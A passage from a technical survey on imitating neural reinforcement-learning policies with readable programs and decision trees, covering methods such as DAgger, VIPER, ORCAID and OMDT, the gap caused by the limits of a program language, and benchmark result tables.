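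ORCAID then runs a DAgger loop. In each round, it runs the current rules, keeps the states where their action is far from the teacher's, adds noisy variants, and refits on all the data. If the new rules earn less reward, it discards them and stops, much as NDPS does.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and with Cubist, an older rule learner whose rules also end in linear formulas but test one reading at a time. All three used DAgger. The table gives average reward as a percentage of the teacher's, with program size in brackets. Program size is roughly the number of coefficients and conditions.

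| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
| Reacher | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
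| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
| Half Cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

ORCAID's advantage is mostly its smaller size. Cubist earned about as much reward or more on most tasks, but on Swimmer it used 45 times as many numbers as ORCAID. Even so, ORCAID's program for Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, contains more than 3,000 numbers, so people are unlikely to read it.

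The double pendulum task, which involves balancing two linked poles on a cart, is unusual. ORCAID and Cubist had the same average squared error on test states, 0.012, but one slightly outperformed the teacher and the other earned 69% of the teacher's reward. Small errors in some states quickly topple the poles, and the average doesn't show which states the errors occur in.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured what DAgger added on two of the nine tasks. On Swimmer, a jointed robot that propels itself through fluid, a tree of depth two earned 90% of the teacher's reward with DAgger and 72% without it. The tree trained without DAgger was also smaller, with a size of 38 instead of 62. The main cause of the loss was the lack of the data DAgger collects, since a tree of depth three trained without DAgger had a size of 65 and still reached only 73%.

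On Pendulum, removing DAgger made no difference to reward at any depth. The noisy starting data probably made DAgger redundant, since Pendulum has only three readings, compared with Swimmer's eight, and noise around a few typical states covers much of what a student will encounter. The choice of starting states mattered on both tasks. Using 5 clusters instead of 15 cut the reward on Pendulum at depth three from 92% to 68%, even with DAgger.

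### Letting a network write the program

Language models can take over parts of this work. Lelis and co-authors use one to supply the starting programs for a local search, a step to which NDPS is very sensitive. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* divides the job as NDPS does, using a language model instead of template enumeration to propose program structures and a numerical optimizer to set the constants. It has no teacher and scores programs on the task itself. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also uses language models to write the policies, without expert data.

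*SCOPE* (2026) uses a teacher in a loop that resembles DAgger. The "policy" is a set of rules written in ordinary language, and the teacher is a strong language model that applies them. The student is a Python program that combines a weaker model's answers to simple classification questions. DAgger gets new inputs by running the student, whereas each round of *SCOPE* uses an adversarial process to generate inputs on which the program may depart from the rules. The teacher labels these inputs, and the search for a program continues on the enlarged dataset. Because the questions are named, a wrong answer can also show which part of the program is at fault.

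A network can also learn to write the whole program at once. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated creatures that wander a grid and eat grass. Each creature has a network of 300 weights that maps 11 inputs to one of five moves. The weights were evolved rather than trained by reinforcement learning.

The program writer is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 5.4 million weights. To train it, Wang and colleagues generated 450,100 random formulas and ran each on random inputs. The transformer learned to recover a formula from 64 of its input-action pairs. To imitate a creature's network, it reads 64 of that network's input-action pairs and writes a formula of at most 30 tokens.

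On 243 evolved creatures, the transformer took 0.63 seconds per formula, or 4.08 seconds when it kept several partial formulas at once. Either way, its formulas agreed with the networks more often on average than those from a genetic search that ran for 45 minutes per creature. Training the transformer took about 28 hours on one GPU, so it saves time only when there are many networks to copy.

One formula from a preliminary experiment reads

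```
argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)
```

and returns the position of the largest entry, where the fourth position means "move down". The creature goes left, up or right towards the most grass, and goes down once its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds all three grass readings. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 inputs.

These inputs, however, were random, not drawn from the creature's life or from runs of the formula, so the 99% figure measures agreement over all conceivable situations, most of which a creature may never face. The three errors could still fall in common situations, or compound as a copied driver's errors do.

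In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang used reinforcement learning to train a full code-writing language model to find a Python program that reproduces a fixed set of inputs and outputs. The model recovered the target perfectly or almost perfectly on 9 of 11 tasks. The targets were themselves Python programs, so an exact answer always existed. An exact answer also exists for the random formulas that Wang and colleagues used for training, but may not exist for a trained or evolved network.

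## Why can a program language be unable to express the teacher's policy?

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights to improve its performance, without restricting the trained policy to Π. The policy may have decision boundaries that the program's tests cannot represent. It may also depend on inputs or memory that the program lacks, or require a longer program than people are willing to read.

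### Boundaries of the wrong shape

Suppose a state is a point (x, y) in the unit square. The teacher goes right when x + y exceeds 1 and left otherwise, so the boundary between the two actions is a diagonal line. A decision tree that tests one coordinate at a time has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

One such staircase divides the square into n vertical strips of equal width. Within a strip, the tree goes right above a fixed height, which is the height of the diagonal at the strip's midpoint. Tree and teacher then disagree in two small triangles per strip, one on each side of the midpoint. Each triangle is 1/(2n) wide and 1/(2n) high, so its area is 1/(8n²). The 2n triangles together cover

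2n · 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n)

of the square. Getting the disagreement down to 1% takes 25 strips and therefore 50 leaves, since every strip has one "left" leaf and one "right" leaf. Halving the error doubles the tree. In a language that allows tests on weighted sums, the single test x + y > 1 is exact.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of readings. The CartPole rule shown earlier has a slanted boundary in four readings, so the same construction would divide three of them into 25 intervals each, giving 25³ = 15,625 columns instead of 25 strips.

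Richer languages also have limits. In the TORCS grammar that Rajabpour and colleagues reproduce, a test can combine readings from many sensors, but each PID controller reads only one. If the teacher eases off the throttle smoothly as both speed and steering angle increase, no program in this language can match it exactly, though adding branches makes the approximation closer.

### States that look the same to the program

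A program cannot treat two states differently if its inputs are the same in both. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) illustrates this with a grid called TunnelVision, where an agent has to reach a goal without touching obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and can head for the goal without turning. The student sees only three cells in front of it, so it has to turn to look around, but the teacher has no reason to demonstrate turning.

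Suppose two states look identical to the program, each makes up 10% of the states visited, and the teacher goes left in one and right in the other. A deterministic program must take the same action in both, so it disagrees with the teacher in at least 10% of states. Mammadov and colleagues point out that the lowest possible imitation loss is above zero whenever such pairs occur with nonzero probability. With a squared-error loss, the program that minimizes the loss can do worse than one that always copies either of the teacher's two actions. If the teacher steers left around an obstacle in one state and equally far right in the other, that program averages the two steering angles and drives straight ahead.

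Sometimes the language doesn't give programs access to information the teacher uses. Karel is a small language for moving an agent around a grid, and its programs check the agent's surroundings with functions such as "front is clear" and "markers present". A network that sees the whole grid can base its next move on a marker ten cells away, but a Karel program can't detect that marker until the agent reaches it.

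### Counting and remembering

Suppose a robot has to knock on a door three times and then step back, and its sensors read the same before every knock. A program without memory gives the same output for the same readings, so it either never knocks or never stops knocking. A network with memory can count the knocks. For the program to count them too, its language must provide a counter, a loop or a set of modes, but the robot doesn't need another sensor.

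A state machine can count to three with a few modes, but some tasks need memory that grows with the length of the task. If a robot follows a random sequence of left and right turns through k junctions and must then retrace its path, there are 2ᵏ possible ways back. A state machine needs at least that many modes to remember which one to take, or 1,024 for ten junctions. A program with a stack, a list from which the last item added comes out first, can handle any number of junctions in a few lines of code. Rajabpour and colleagues propose such tasks as benchmarks because neural networks have trouble learning to use stacks. In these tasks, a language with a stack might express a good policy that the teacher never learned.

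### Limits on size

If a task has finitely many states and a tree's tests can distinguish them all, a large enough tree can express any deterministic policy. *1-2-3-Go!* (2024) describes the usual construction, which keeps splitting until all the states in each leaf share one action. This tree may be far too large to read, so people often limit its depth. A tree of depth three has at most seven tests and eight leaves. It can approximate the diagonal teacher with a staircase of four strips, which disagrees with the teacher on 1/16 of the square.

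Limiting a decision tree's size need not reduce its reward much. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* measures the loss by finding the best tree of a given size directly, without a teacher. It describes the task and the tree together as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent the test at each node and the action at each leaf, while others represent how often the policy takes each action in each state. A solver then maximizes the expected reward and, given enough time, proves that no tree of that size can do better. In 8 of 13 small tasks, trees with seven tests performed nearly as well as the best policy of any size.

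### When the program exists but the search misses it

A search can also fail when Π contains a perfect copy of the teacher. Suppose the teacher goes right when exactly one of x and y exceeds 1/2, and left otherwise. A tree with three tests and four leaves reproduces this policy. The standard method grows a tree greedily, adding at each step the test that most improves the fit. Here, any first test splits the square into two parts that each contain equal areas of "left" and "right", so no single test improves the fit. A greedy learner that requires an improvement stops with one leaf and is wrong on half the square.

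Searching every tree would avoid this, but it is rarely practical. *1-2-3-Go!* notes that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Practical learners therefore use heuristics.

### Splitting the performance gap

Let "best" stand for the program in Π with the lowest cost. The performance gap then has two parts:

J(student) − J(teacher) = [J(best) − J(teacher)] + [J(student) − J(best)].

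The first bracket is the gap due to the language, and only a different language or teacher can change it. The second is the gap due to imitation and search. If the teacher scores 100, the best program 104 and the student 115, where lower is better, the language accounts for 4 of the 15 points between teacher and student, and the other 11 are avoidable in principle.

The first bracket, unlike the second, can be negative, because a trained network isn't always optimal. ORCAID's program for the double pendulum got 103% of its teacher's reward, so its language contains a program better than the teacher, unless that margin was noise.

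Usually nobody knows the best program in a language, but any good program in it limits how much of the gap can be due to the language and how much must be due to imitation and search. In the CartPole experiment with NDPS, the program tuned by Bayesian optimization scored 55 points below the teacher, and the one tuned by the constraint solver scored 15 below. The language therefore accounts for at most 15 of the 55 points, and imitation and search account for at least 40.

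*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap into three errors. Optimization error comes from an imperfect search, finite-sample error from too few demonstrations, and misspecification error from a teacher outside Π. The first two belong in the second bracket, which also contains the loss from choosing a program because it resembles the teacher when another program would perform better.

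### Why more rounds of DAgger do not help

More rounds of DAgger can reduce the regret, but they don't remove the term uTε_N from the bound by Ross and colleagues, because ε_N is the minimum loss over the programs in Π.

For the diagonal teacher and a limit of eight leaves, ε_N is 1/16 if the students' runs spread evenly over the square and the four-strip staircase is the best tree available. With u = 5 and T = 100, the bound on the extra cost is then about 31, however long DAgger runs.

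ε_N can change between rounds because new students visit new states. It can be zero for a teacher outside Π if the runs avoid every state where the programs can't match the teacher. But if the runs keep reaching such states, ε_N stays above zero, and more labels only make the estimate of the mismatch more precise. The student's actual extra cost may still be well below the bound, because many mismatches may be harmless.

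### What theory still guarantees

The newer results in favour of plain copying assume a realizable teacher. Sriraman and colleagues mention misspecification, the learning theorists' term for a teacher outside Π, as one proposed reason why interactive methods often do better in practice. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, work out what happens to plain copying in that case. They compare how likely the student and the teacher are to produce each possible run, using the squared Hellinger distance D². It is 0 if both produce every run with the same probability and 2 if they never produce the same run. The guarantees have the form

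D²(student, teacher) ≤ C · min over π in Π of D²(π, teacher) + sampling error.

More recordings reduce only the sampling error. The minimum is the mismatch between the teacher's policy and the closest policy in Π, and C is the factor by which the method amplifies that mismatch.

For the log loss, C grows roughly as T·log W, where W is the largest ratio of the teacher's probability for an action to the probability that a policy in Π gives it. Deterministic programs give probability zero to every action but one, so W can be infinite. If every program in Π fails to match at least one recorded action, they all have infinite log loss, and the loss cannot rank them.

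Knowing the teacher's action probabilities, which many networks output, solves this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues mix a small share λ = 1/(T²n) of the teacher's probability into the program's before taking the logarithm, where n is the number of recorded runs. This keeps the loss finite, and C grows roughly as T·log(Tn) for any Π. If teacher and program are both deterministic, each mismatch adds log(T²n) to the loss, or about 16 for T = 100 and n = 1,000, and matches add nothing. The smoothed loss therefore ranks such programs by their number of mismatches, as the simplest imitation loss does.

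Another method, the ρ-estimator, keeps C constant however long the runs are. It compares every pair of policies on the probabilities they give to whole runs, and picks the policy that loses by the least in its worst comparison. This is impractical when Π is large, but for a shortlist of K programs it takes time proportional to K²nT, which is manageable when K is small.

Even with a constant C, the guarantee may be weak for programs, because D² can be large even when the program and teacher disagree at few steps. For deterministic policies, D² is twice the probability that the two differ anywhere in a run. A program that disagrees with the teacher at 1% of steps, independently from step to step, differs from it somewhere in about 63% of 100-step runs. Its D² is about 1.27 out of 2, even if every disagreement is harmless. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends a selective form of imitation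 to teachers outside Π, but its guarantee similarly weakens as the best program becomes more likely to deviate from the teacher at some point in a run.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that C must grow at least in proportion to T for any method that fits the policy one time step at a time, including some interactive methods. But their construction gives the student a separate rule for each time step and makes the misfit exponentially small, so the result may matter little for a program that applies the same rule at every step.

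Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure misfit in lost reward instead. Their method, GUITAR, uses recordings of the teacher to learn reward functions that separate the teacher's behaviour from the student's, and trains the student on them by reinforcement learning. With unlimited recordings, the shortfall is at most about

T·ε_Π + T²·ε + T·√(log|R| / m),

where ε is the error of the reinforcement learning step, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and m is the number of rounds. More practice shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. To define ε_Π, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take the teacher's states and ask how much an unrestricted policy could improve on the current student there, compared with the best policy in Π. A program that differs from the teacher harmlessly adds nothing to ε_Π. Still, ε_Π is a worst case over all policies in Π and all candidate rewards. The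 analysis also assumes that Π is convex, which a set of single programs is not.

GUITAR can start its practice runs from states in the recordings, which reduces exploration but can waste effort when the teacher is outside Π. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where a barrier blocked the teacher's route. Practice runs that started from states a feasible policy visits worked better than runs that started from the teacher's states.

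Without assumptions like these, even perfect knowledge of the teacher's values may not help. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this with a task that resembles a combination lock. Each program in Π enters a fixed code of left and right moves, and one code earns the full reward of 1. A wrong code usually leads to a random final state, where one of two actions also earns 1, but the correct action varies from state to state without any pattern. The teacher takes the correct action in every such state, so it can recover from any wrong start. Its values are therefore 1 for both actions at every step before the last digit of the code, so they don't help identify the earlier digits.

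A student then needs a number of queries proportional to the number of programs, which is about a trillion for a code of 40 moves. If the teacher were in Π, an interactive method called AggreVaTe would need on the order of 750,000 runs, ignoring constants, to get within 1/4 of the teacher's reward. In this task the right code earns as much as the teacher, so the language contributes nothing to the performance gap and all the difficulty is in the search. Real tasks usually offer more clues, but even when a language contains an excellent program, a teacher may not be able to lead the search to it.

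### Where the term comes from

Rajabpour and colleagues credit the term "representation gap" to Qiu and Zhu, but Qiu and Zhu's main text instead refers to a "nontrivial distillation gap" and a "significant performance gap". Qiu and Zhu attribute the lower performance to the very different policy spaces of networks and programs. "Representation gap" therefore seems to be a later label for their idea.

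The idea also predates that paper. In 2011, Ross and colleagues used ε_N to measure how far a policy class falls short of a teacher on the collected states. In 2018, Verma and colleagues described the network as an approximation of the program they were looking for. In their 2019 paper, they treated programmatic form as a constraint on the policy.

Other papers use different names for related quantities. Mammadov and colleagues use the term "irreducible imitation gap" when the student lacks some of the teacher's inputs. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define misspecification error as a difference in performance, so it is closer to the part of the performance gap due to the language than to the representation gap.

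## Is the program that copies the teacher best also the best program?

If a program in the language can reproduce the teacher exactly, that program earns the same reward as the teacher. If none can, every program acts differently from the teacher in some states, and the program that does so least often can still earn one of the lowest rewards.

### The corridor

The two programs "always left" and "always right", from the example by Bastani and colleagues, move through a corridor of numbered cells. With a time limit of T = 30 steps it looks like this:

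```
cell      −9    −8    −7   …    0   …    8     9
reward     0     0     0        0        0    29.5
                 ↓
             room: 30
```

The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left, right or down. It can move down only from cell −8, which leads to a room worth 30 points. Cell 9 is worth T minus a small constant α, here 0.5. The run ends when the agent leaves the room, walks out of either end of the corridor, or tries an impossible move, such as going down from any other cell.

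The teacher walks left to cell −8, goes down and earns 30. The program "always left" differs from the teacher in only one of the ten cells it visits, cell −8, but there it walks past the way down, so it earns nothing. "Always right" earns 29.5, although it differs from the teacher in nine of the ten cells it visits. Even from cell 8, the teacher would walk sixteen cells back to cell −8 for the extra half point.

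Counting disagreements therefore selects the wrong program, and more rounds of DAgger don't correct this. The teacher's run gives eight "left" labels and one "down" label, so the first student is the program "always left", and its own runs add more labels of the same kind.

### What each mistake costs

The remedy is to weight each disagreement by the reward it loses. Let V(s) be the total reward from state s onwards when the teacher acts throughout. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward when the agent takes action a in s and the teacher acts from the next step on. The loss of a program π in state s is then

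V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

In cell 3, going right has a loss of 0, because the teacher could still walk back to the room in time. In cell 8, going right has a loss of 0.5, because the agent then can't get back from cell 9. In cell −8, going left has a loss of 30. Over its own run, "always right" has a total loss of 0.5 and "always left" has a total loss of 30. These totals equal the amounts by which the two programs fall short of the teacher.

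This holds for every program. Let s₀, s₁, … be the states of the student's run, and r(sₜ) the reward in state sₜ. Taking the student's action in sₜ and then handing over to the teacher earns r(sₜ) now and V(sₜ₊₁) later, on average. The expected sum of the losses is therefore

E Σₜ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, π(sₜ))] = E Σₜ [V(sₜ) − r(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] = V(s₀) − E Σₜ r(sₜ).

The intermediate values cancel, and the value after the last step is zero. This leaves the teacher's expected reward minus the student's, which equals J(student) − J(teacher).

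The older analysis by Ross and colleagues charged every mismatch the same worst-case amount u. Q-DAgger, the variant by Bastani and colleagues, charges by Q-values instead, and its bound has no u:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε_N + O(1).

The symbol ε_N now stands for the lowest average weighted loss that any program in Π achieves on the collected states. It stays small if some program is accurate in the critical states, even if that program is often wrong elsewhere.

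### An earlier version, and where it fails

The idea of weighting mistakes by how much harm they do is older than Q-DAgger. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. A student that drives straight over the edge may match the teacher very well, because once the car has gone over, the teacher's answer is always "straight ahead". The paper's method, AggreVaTe, lets the student drive up to a randomly chosen step and try an action there. The teacher then drives for the rest of the run, and the cost from the trial action onwards becomes that action's label. The next student is the program whose actions have the lowest total cost on all the data so far.

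In the corridor, this method would find the correct program on the first fit if it had the cost of every action. On the teacher's run, going left in cell −8 has a cost of 30, while going right has a cost of zero because the teacher then comes back and goes down.

Q-values can mislead when the teacher can do something that no program in Π can. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same goal. The short road is narrow, with a cliff on either side, and only the teacher can drive it safely. Some programs in Π can drive the long road safely.

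Suppose the long road adds 5 minutes to the journey and a fall counts as 100. At the fork, the short road has a high Q-value because the Q-value is calculated with the teacher driving the rest of the way. A program's loss there is 0 if it takes the short road and 5 if it takes the long one. The recorded run continues along the short road, where every program in Π would fall, so either choice is followed by a further loss of 100 in the recorded states. The fit therefore selects a program that takes the short road, with a total loss of 100 rather than 105, even though one that takes the long road would lose only 5 minutes on its own run.

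The loss equals the true shortfall only when it is measured on the states that the program itself reaches. DAgger and its variants fit each new program to states that the teacher and earlier students reached, so a program's behaviour in those states counts toward its loss even if it would avoid them.

*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses the Q-value loss for an overloaded language-model service, where a policy decides which requests get a lower-quality answer. The teacher is a policy computed by dynamic programming, and the student is a decision tree with leaves that engineers can apply as rules. The tree's score is the extra cost of its action in each state, summed over states and weighted by how often the teacher reaches them. Since the tree may reach different states, the paper also simulates it to estimate its real cost.

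### How VIPER works

VIPER, the best-known method for extracting decision trees from networks, is the practical form of Q-DAgger. In this report's terms it runs as follows:

```
1  D ← empty dataset
2  for i = 1 to N:
3      run the latest tree M times (in round 1, the teacher)
4      D ← D plus each state visited, with the teacher's action
5      D′ ← sample from D, choosing states in proportion to w(s)
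6      tree i ← CART fitted to D′
7  return the tree that does best in validation
```

Line 5 is the difference from DAgger. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

or the reward lost by taking the worst possible action in s. States with a large weight appear many times in D′, and harmless ones hardly at all. CART is the greedy tree-growing method described earlier. Because VIPER changes the data and not the learner, existing software for CART works without modification.

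Some teachers output action probabilities but no Q-values. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value. A state's weight is then large when the teacher gives some action a probability near zero, so the weight measures lost reward only indirectly.

### Does VIPER solve the corridor?

VIPER's weight differs from the exact loss because it depends on the worst available action, while the exact loss depends on the action the program takes. In almost every cell of the corridor, the worst action is "down", which ends the run with no reward. In cell −8 it is "left", which also leads to no reward. The weight is therefore 30 in all 17 cells from −8 to 8, and zero in the two end cells, where the choice of action makes no difference.

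The original problem returns when the weights are equal. On their own runs, "always left" has one mismatch with a weight of 30, and "always right" has nine, each also weighted 30, for a total of 270. The totals are the same on the teacher's run. VIPER therefore selects "always left" in every round, so validation in line 7 has no other candidate to choose.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the exact loss ranks the two programs correctly, but Q-DAgger and VIPER instead minimize an upper bound on it that is easier to optimize. The performance guarantee still holds in the corridor, but it is vacuous because the term Tε_N is at least 30, the teacher's total reward.

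Leaving impossible moves out of the minimum would only partly fix this. On the teacher's run, the weight would then be zero everywhere except in cell −8, where the label is "down". Both programs get that label wrong, so they would tie. To separate them, the method has to distinguish a harmless wrong action from a ruinous one. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) makes the same criticism of VIPER's tree learning and proposes a method that evaluates every action by its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

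VIPER's weight is more useful when some states have no ruinous action. In Pong, for example, the paddle's position matters little while the ball is moving away, but one wrong move can lose the point when the ball is about to arrive. The weight then separates critical states from harmless ones, though it is still the same for every wrong action in a given state.

### How large the trees are

On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, instead of the screen image. The teacher was a deep Q-network (a network trained to estimate Q-values) with a perfect score of 21. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 games. The table gives the number of nodes (tests and leaves) in the smallest tree that reached each score.

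| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

DAgger's trees are 4 to 27 times larger than VIPER's. Bastani and colleagues think this is likely because VIPER concentrates on critical states. Gaining the last point requires a much larger tree with both methods, and with VIPER the tree becomes six times larger. A tree with 769 nodes is small enough for a computer to check, which was the purpose of the work, but it is not easy to read.

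On CartPole, a tree with only 3 nodes (one test and two leaves) earned the full reward of 200. On Half Cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

The 4% loss on Half Cheetah is partly due to a generous size limit and a teacher that performed only moderately well. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which limited distilled trees to a size of 1,024, the Half Cheetah tree earned 5,023 and its teacher 8,898. Under the same limit, trees for Acrobot and MountainCar came within two points of their teachers. On Lunar Lander, the tree outscored its teacher, 233 to 149.

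VIPER's advantage over DAgger may not extend to trees small enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compares VIPER with a simpler DAgger-style method and finds similar performance for small trees. A tree is also not always the right kind of program. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of small program copied from expert networks and finds that no kind gives the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task.

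*MAVIPER* extends VIPER to agents that must coordinate. In one of its tasks, two defenders must cover two targets, so one defender's correct move is wasted if the other's tree can't make the matching move. The method therefore grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding each test to a tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do and drops examples in which too few agents would act correctly. When it weights examples, it also averages over the other agents' possible actions. With trees of depth six or less, MAVIPER coordinated better in three simulated environments than a version that trained each tree separately with networks playing the other agents. Both versions generally beat plain copying.

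### Comparing copies with the best possible trees

Measuring the performance lost through imitation requires the best program in the language for comparison. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* provides it for small tasks using OMDT, the mixed-integer program described earlier.

The comparison with VIPER used 13 tasks and trees of depth three. VIPER had an ideal teacher, an optimal policy with exact Q-values, so where it scores lower, a badly trained network isn't the reason. Each method had up to two hours, and the scores are averages over three runs. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the best policy of any size. The last column shows whether OMDT proved that no better tree of depth three exists.

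| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT | Proved best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
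| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

OMDT did better than VIPER on eight tasks, equally well on three and worse on two. Where OMDT proved its tree optimal, the performance gap can be divided into the part due to the language and the part due to imitation and search. On the smallest Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, VIPER's tree falls 0.33 short of the best policy, with 0.04 due to the language and 0.29 due to imitation and search.

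Not all of the second part comes from imitation. The XOR task resembles the earlier example in which no first test improves the fit, so CART's greedy search probably explains much of VIPER's score of 0.34. A better tree learner could avoid this problem while still imitating the teacher.

Frozen Lake 12×12 shows more clearly how imitation itself hurts performance. The optimal teacher often passes through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher there. But the tree can't follow the teacher's whole route, and its own runs never reach that part. Too few leaves remain for the left-hand part, where it walks into holes. This is the two-roads problem again, and more runtime doesn't solve it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also warns that VIPER's trees perform poorly when they approximate the teacher badly.

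VIPER has the advantage on large tasks. On tic-tac-toe, it took about 21 seconds to find a tree that scored nearly twice as high as the one OMDT had found after two hours. OMDT also needs the complete list of states and transition probabilities, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator and a teacher.

### A worse policy with a much smaller tree

Newer methods search for optimal trees faster. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) begins with a maze in which a robot slips into an unintended neighbouring cell 10% of the time. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps on average.

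In one cell of a staircase-shaped passage, the smaller tree drives the robot into a wall until it happens to slip upwards. This looks like a mistake, but it rarely matters because the rest of the policy steers the robot away from the staircase. An imitation loss that counts disagreements would still penalize the tree in that cell.

The tool dtPaynt searches for the best tree up to a given depth. It first computes the best policy in a set of policies, whether or not a small tree can represent it. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the set. Otherwise, a constraint solver checks whether a small tree can represent the policy, and if not, dtPaynt splits the set and repeats the process. On larger tasks with up to 10,000 states, dtPaynt never did worse than OMDT at any depth up to eight, and usually did much better.

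Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared dtPaynt with dtControl, a tool that converts an optimal policy into a tree that copies it exactly. On a consensus protocol, dtPaynt's tree was 38 times smaller and still scored above 0.93 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced an exact copy from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. Copying can be the better choice, since dtControl usually finishes within seconds and sometimes finds the smaller tree.

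One task with a million states has an optimal policy that needs no tests. This policy always chooses the same action, or picks at random where that action is unavailable. The exact copy of the computed optimal policy needed about 393,000 tests. Both policies are optimal, so the extra tests only reproduce arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Ignoring those choices would add nothing to the exact Q-value loss, but every departure from them adds to a count of disagreements.

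In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the best interpretable policy and the behaviour of an optimal black box. Their method alternates between evaluating the current tree and solving for a better one, which avoids encoding the whole task in a single optimization problem. With an hour per task, it beat OMDT on five of nine tasks and lost on four. When it started from a tree OMDT had found in five minutes, its score on a 4,093-state protocol rose to 0.64, compared with 0.05 for OMDT alone. The experiments did not include VIPER, so they measure progress in direct search but not how much performance is lost by imitating a teacher.

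### When nobody can compute the best tree

Most reinforcement learning tasks have too many states for these methods. Researchers can still train a tree directly on reward and compare it with a distilled one, but they won't know whether either tree is the best.

Marton and colleagues made this comparison with their method, SYMPOL. SYMPOL's trees averaged 50 nodes, while the distilled trees averaged 60 at depth five and 292 at depth eight. Rewards are averages over five training runs with five test episodes each.

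| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

On Pendulum, the directly trained tree recovered most of the score lost in distillation, so the limits of what a tree can express can't be the main cause of the distilled trees' poor scores. On Lunar Lander, every tree scored far below the network, and the experiment can't show whether a good tree of that size exists. Distillation did at least as well as direct training on Mountain Car, and on Acrobot when larger trees were allowed.

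*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) compared VIPER with DTPO, a direct training method, on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree and three runs per task. Neither method won overall. VIPER had the higher average reward on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, but many of the differences were small.

VIPER's results followed those of its teacher, this time a trained deep Q-network. In 3D navigation, the teacher and VIPER's tree both earned 0, while DTPO's tree earned 49. In the tiger task, the teacher caught the antelope in 19% of runs, VIPER's tree in 27% and DTPO's in all of them. On Frozen Lake 12×12, the teacher was good, succeeding in 64% of runs, and VIPER's tree succeeded in 62%, compared with 15% for DTPO's.

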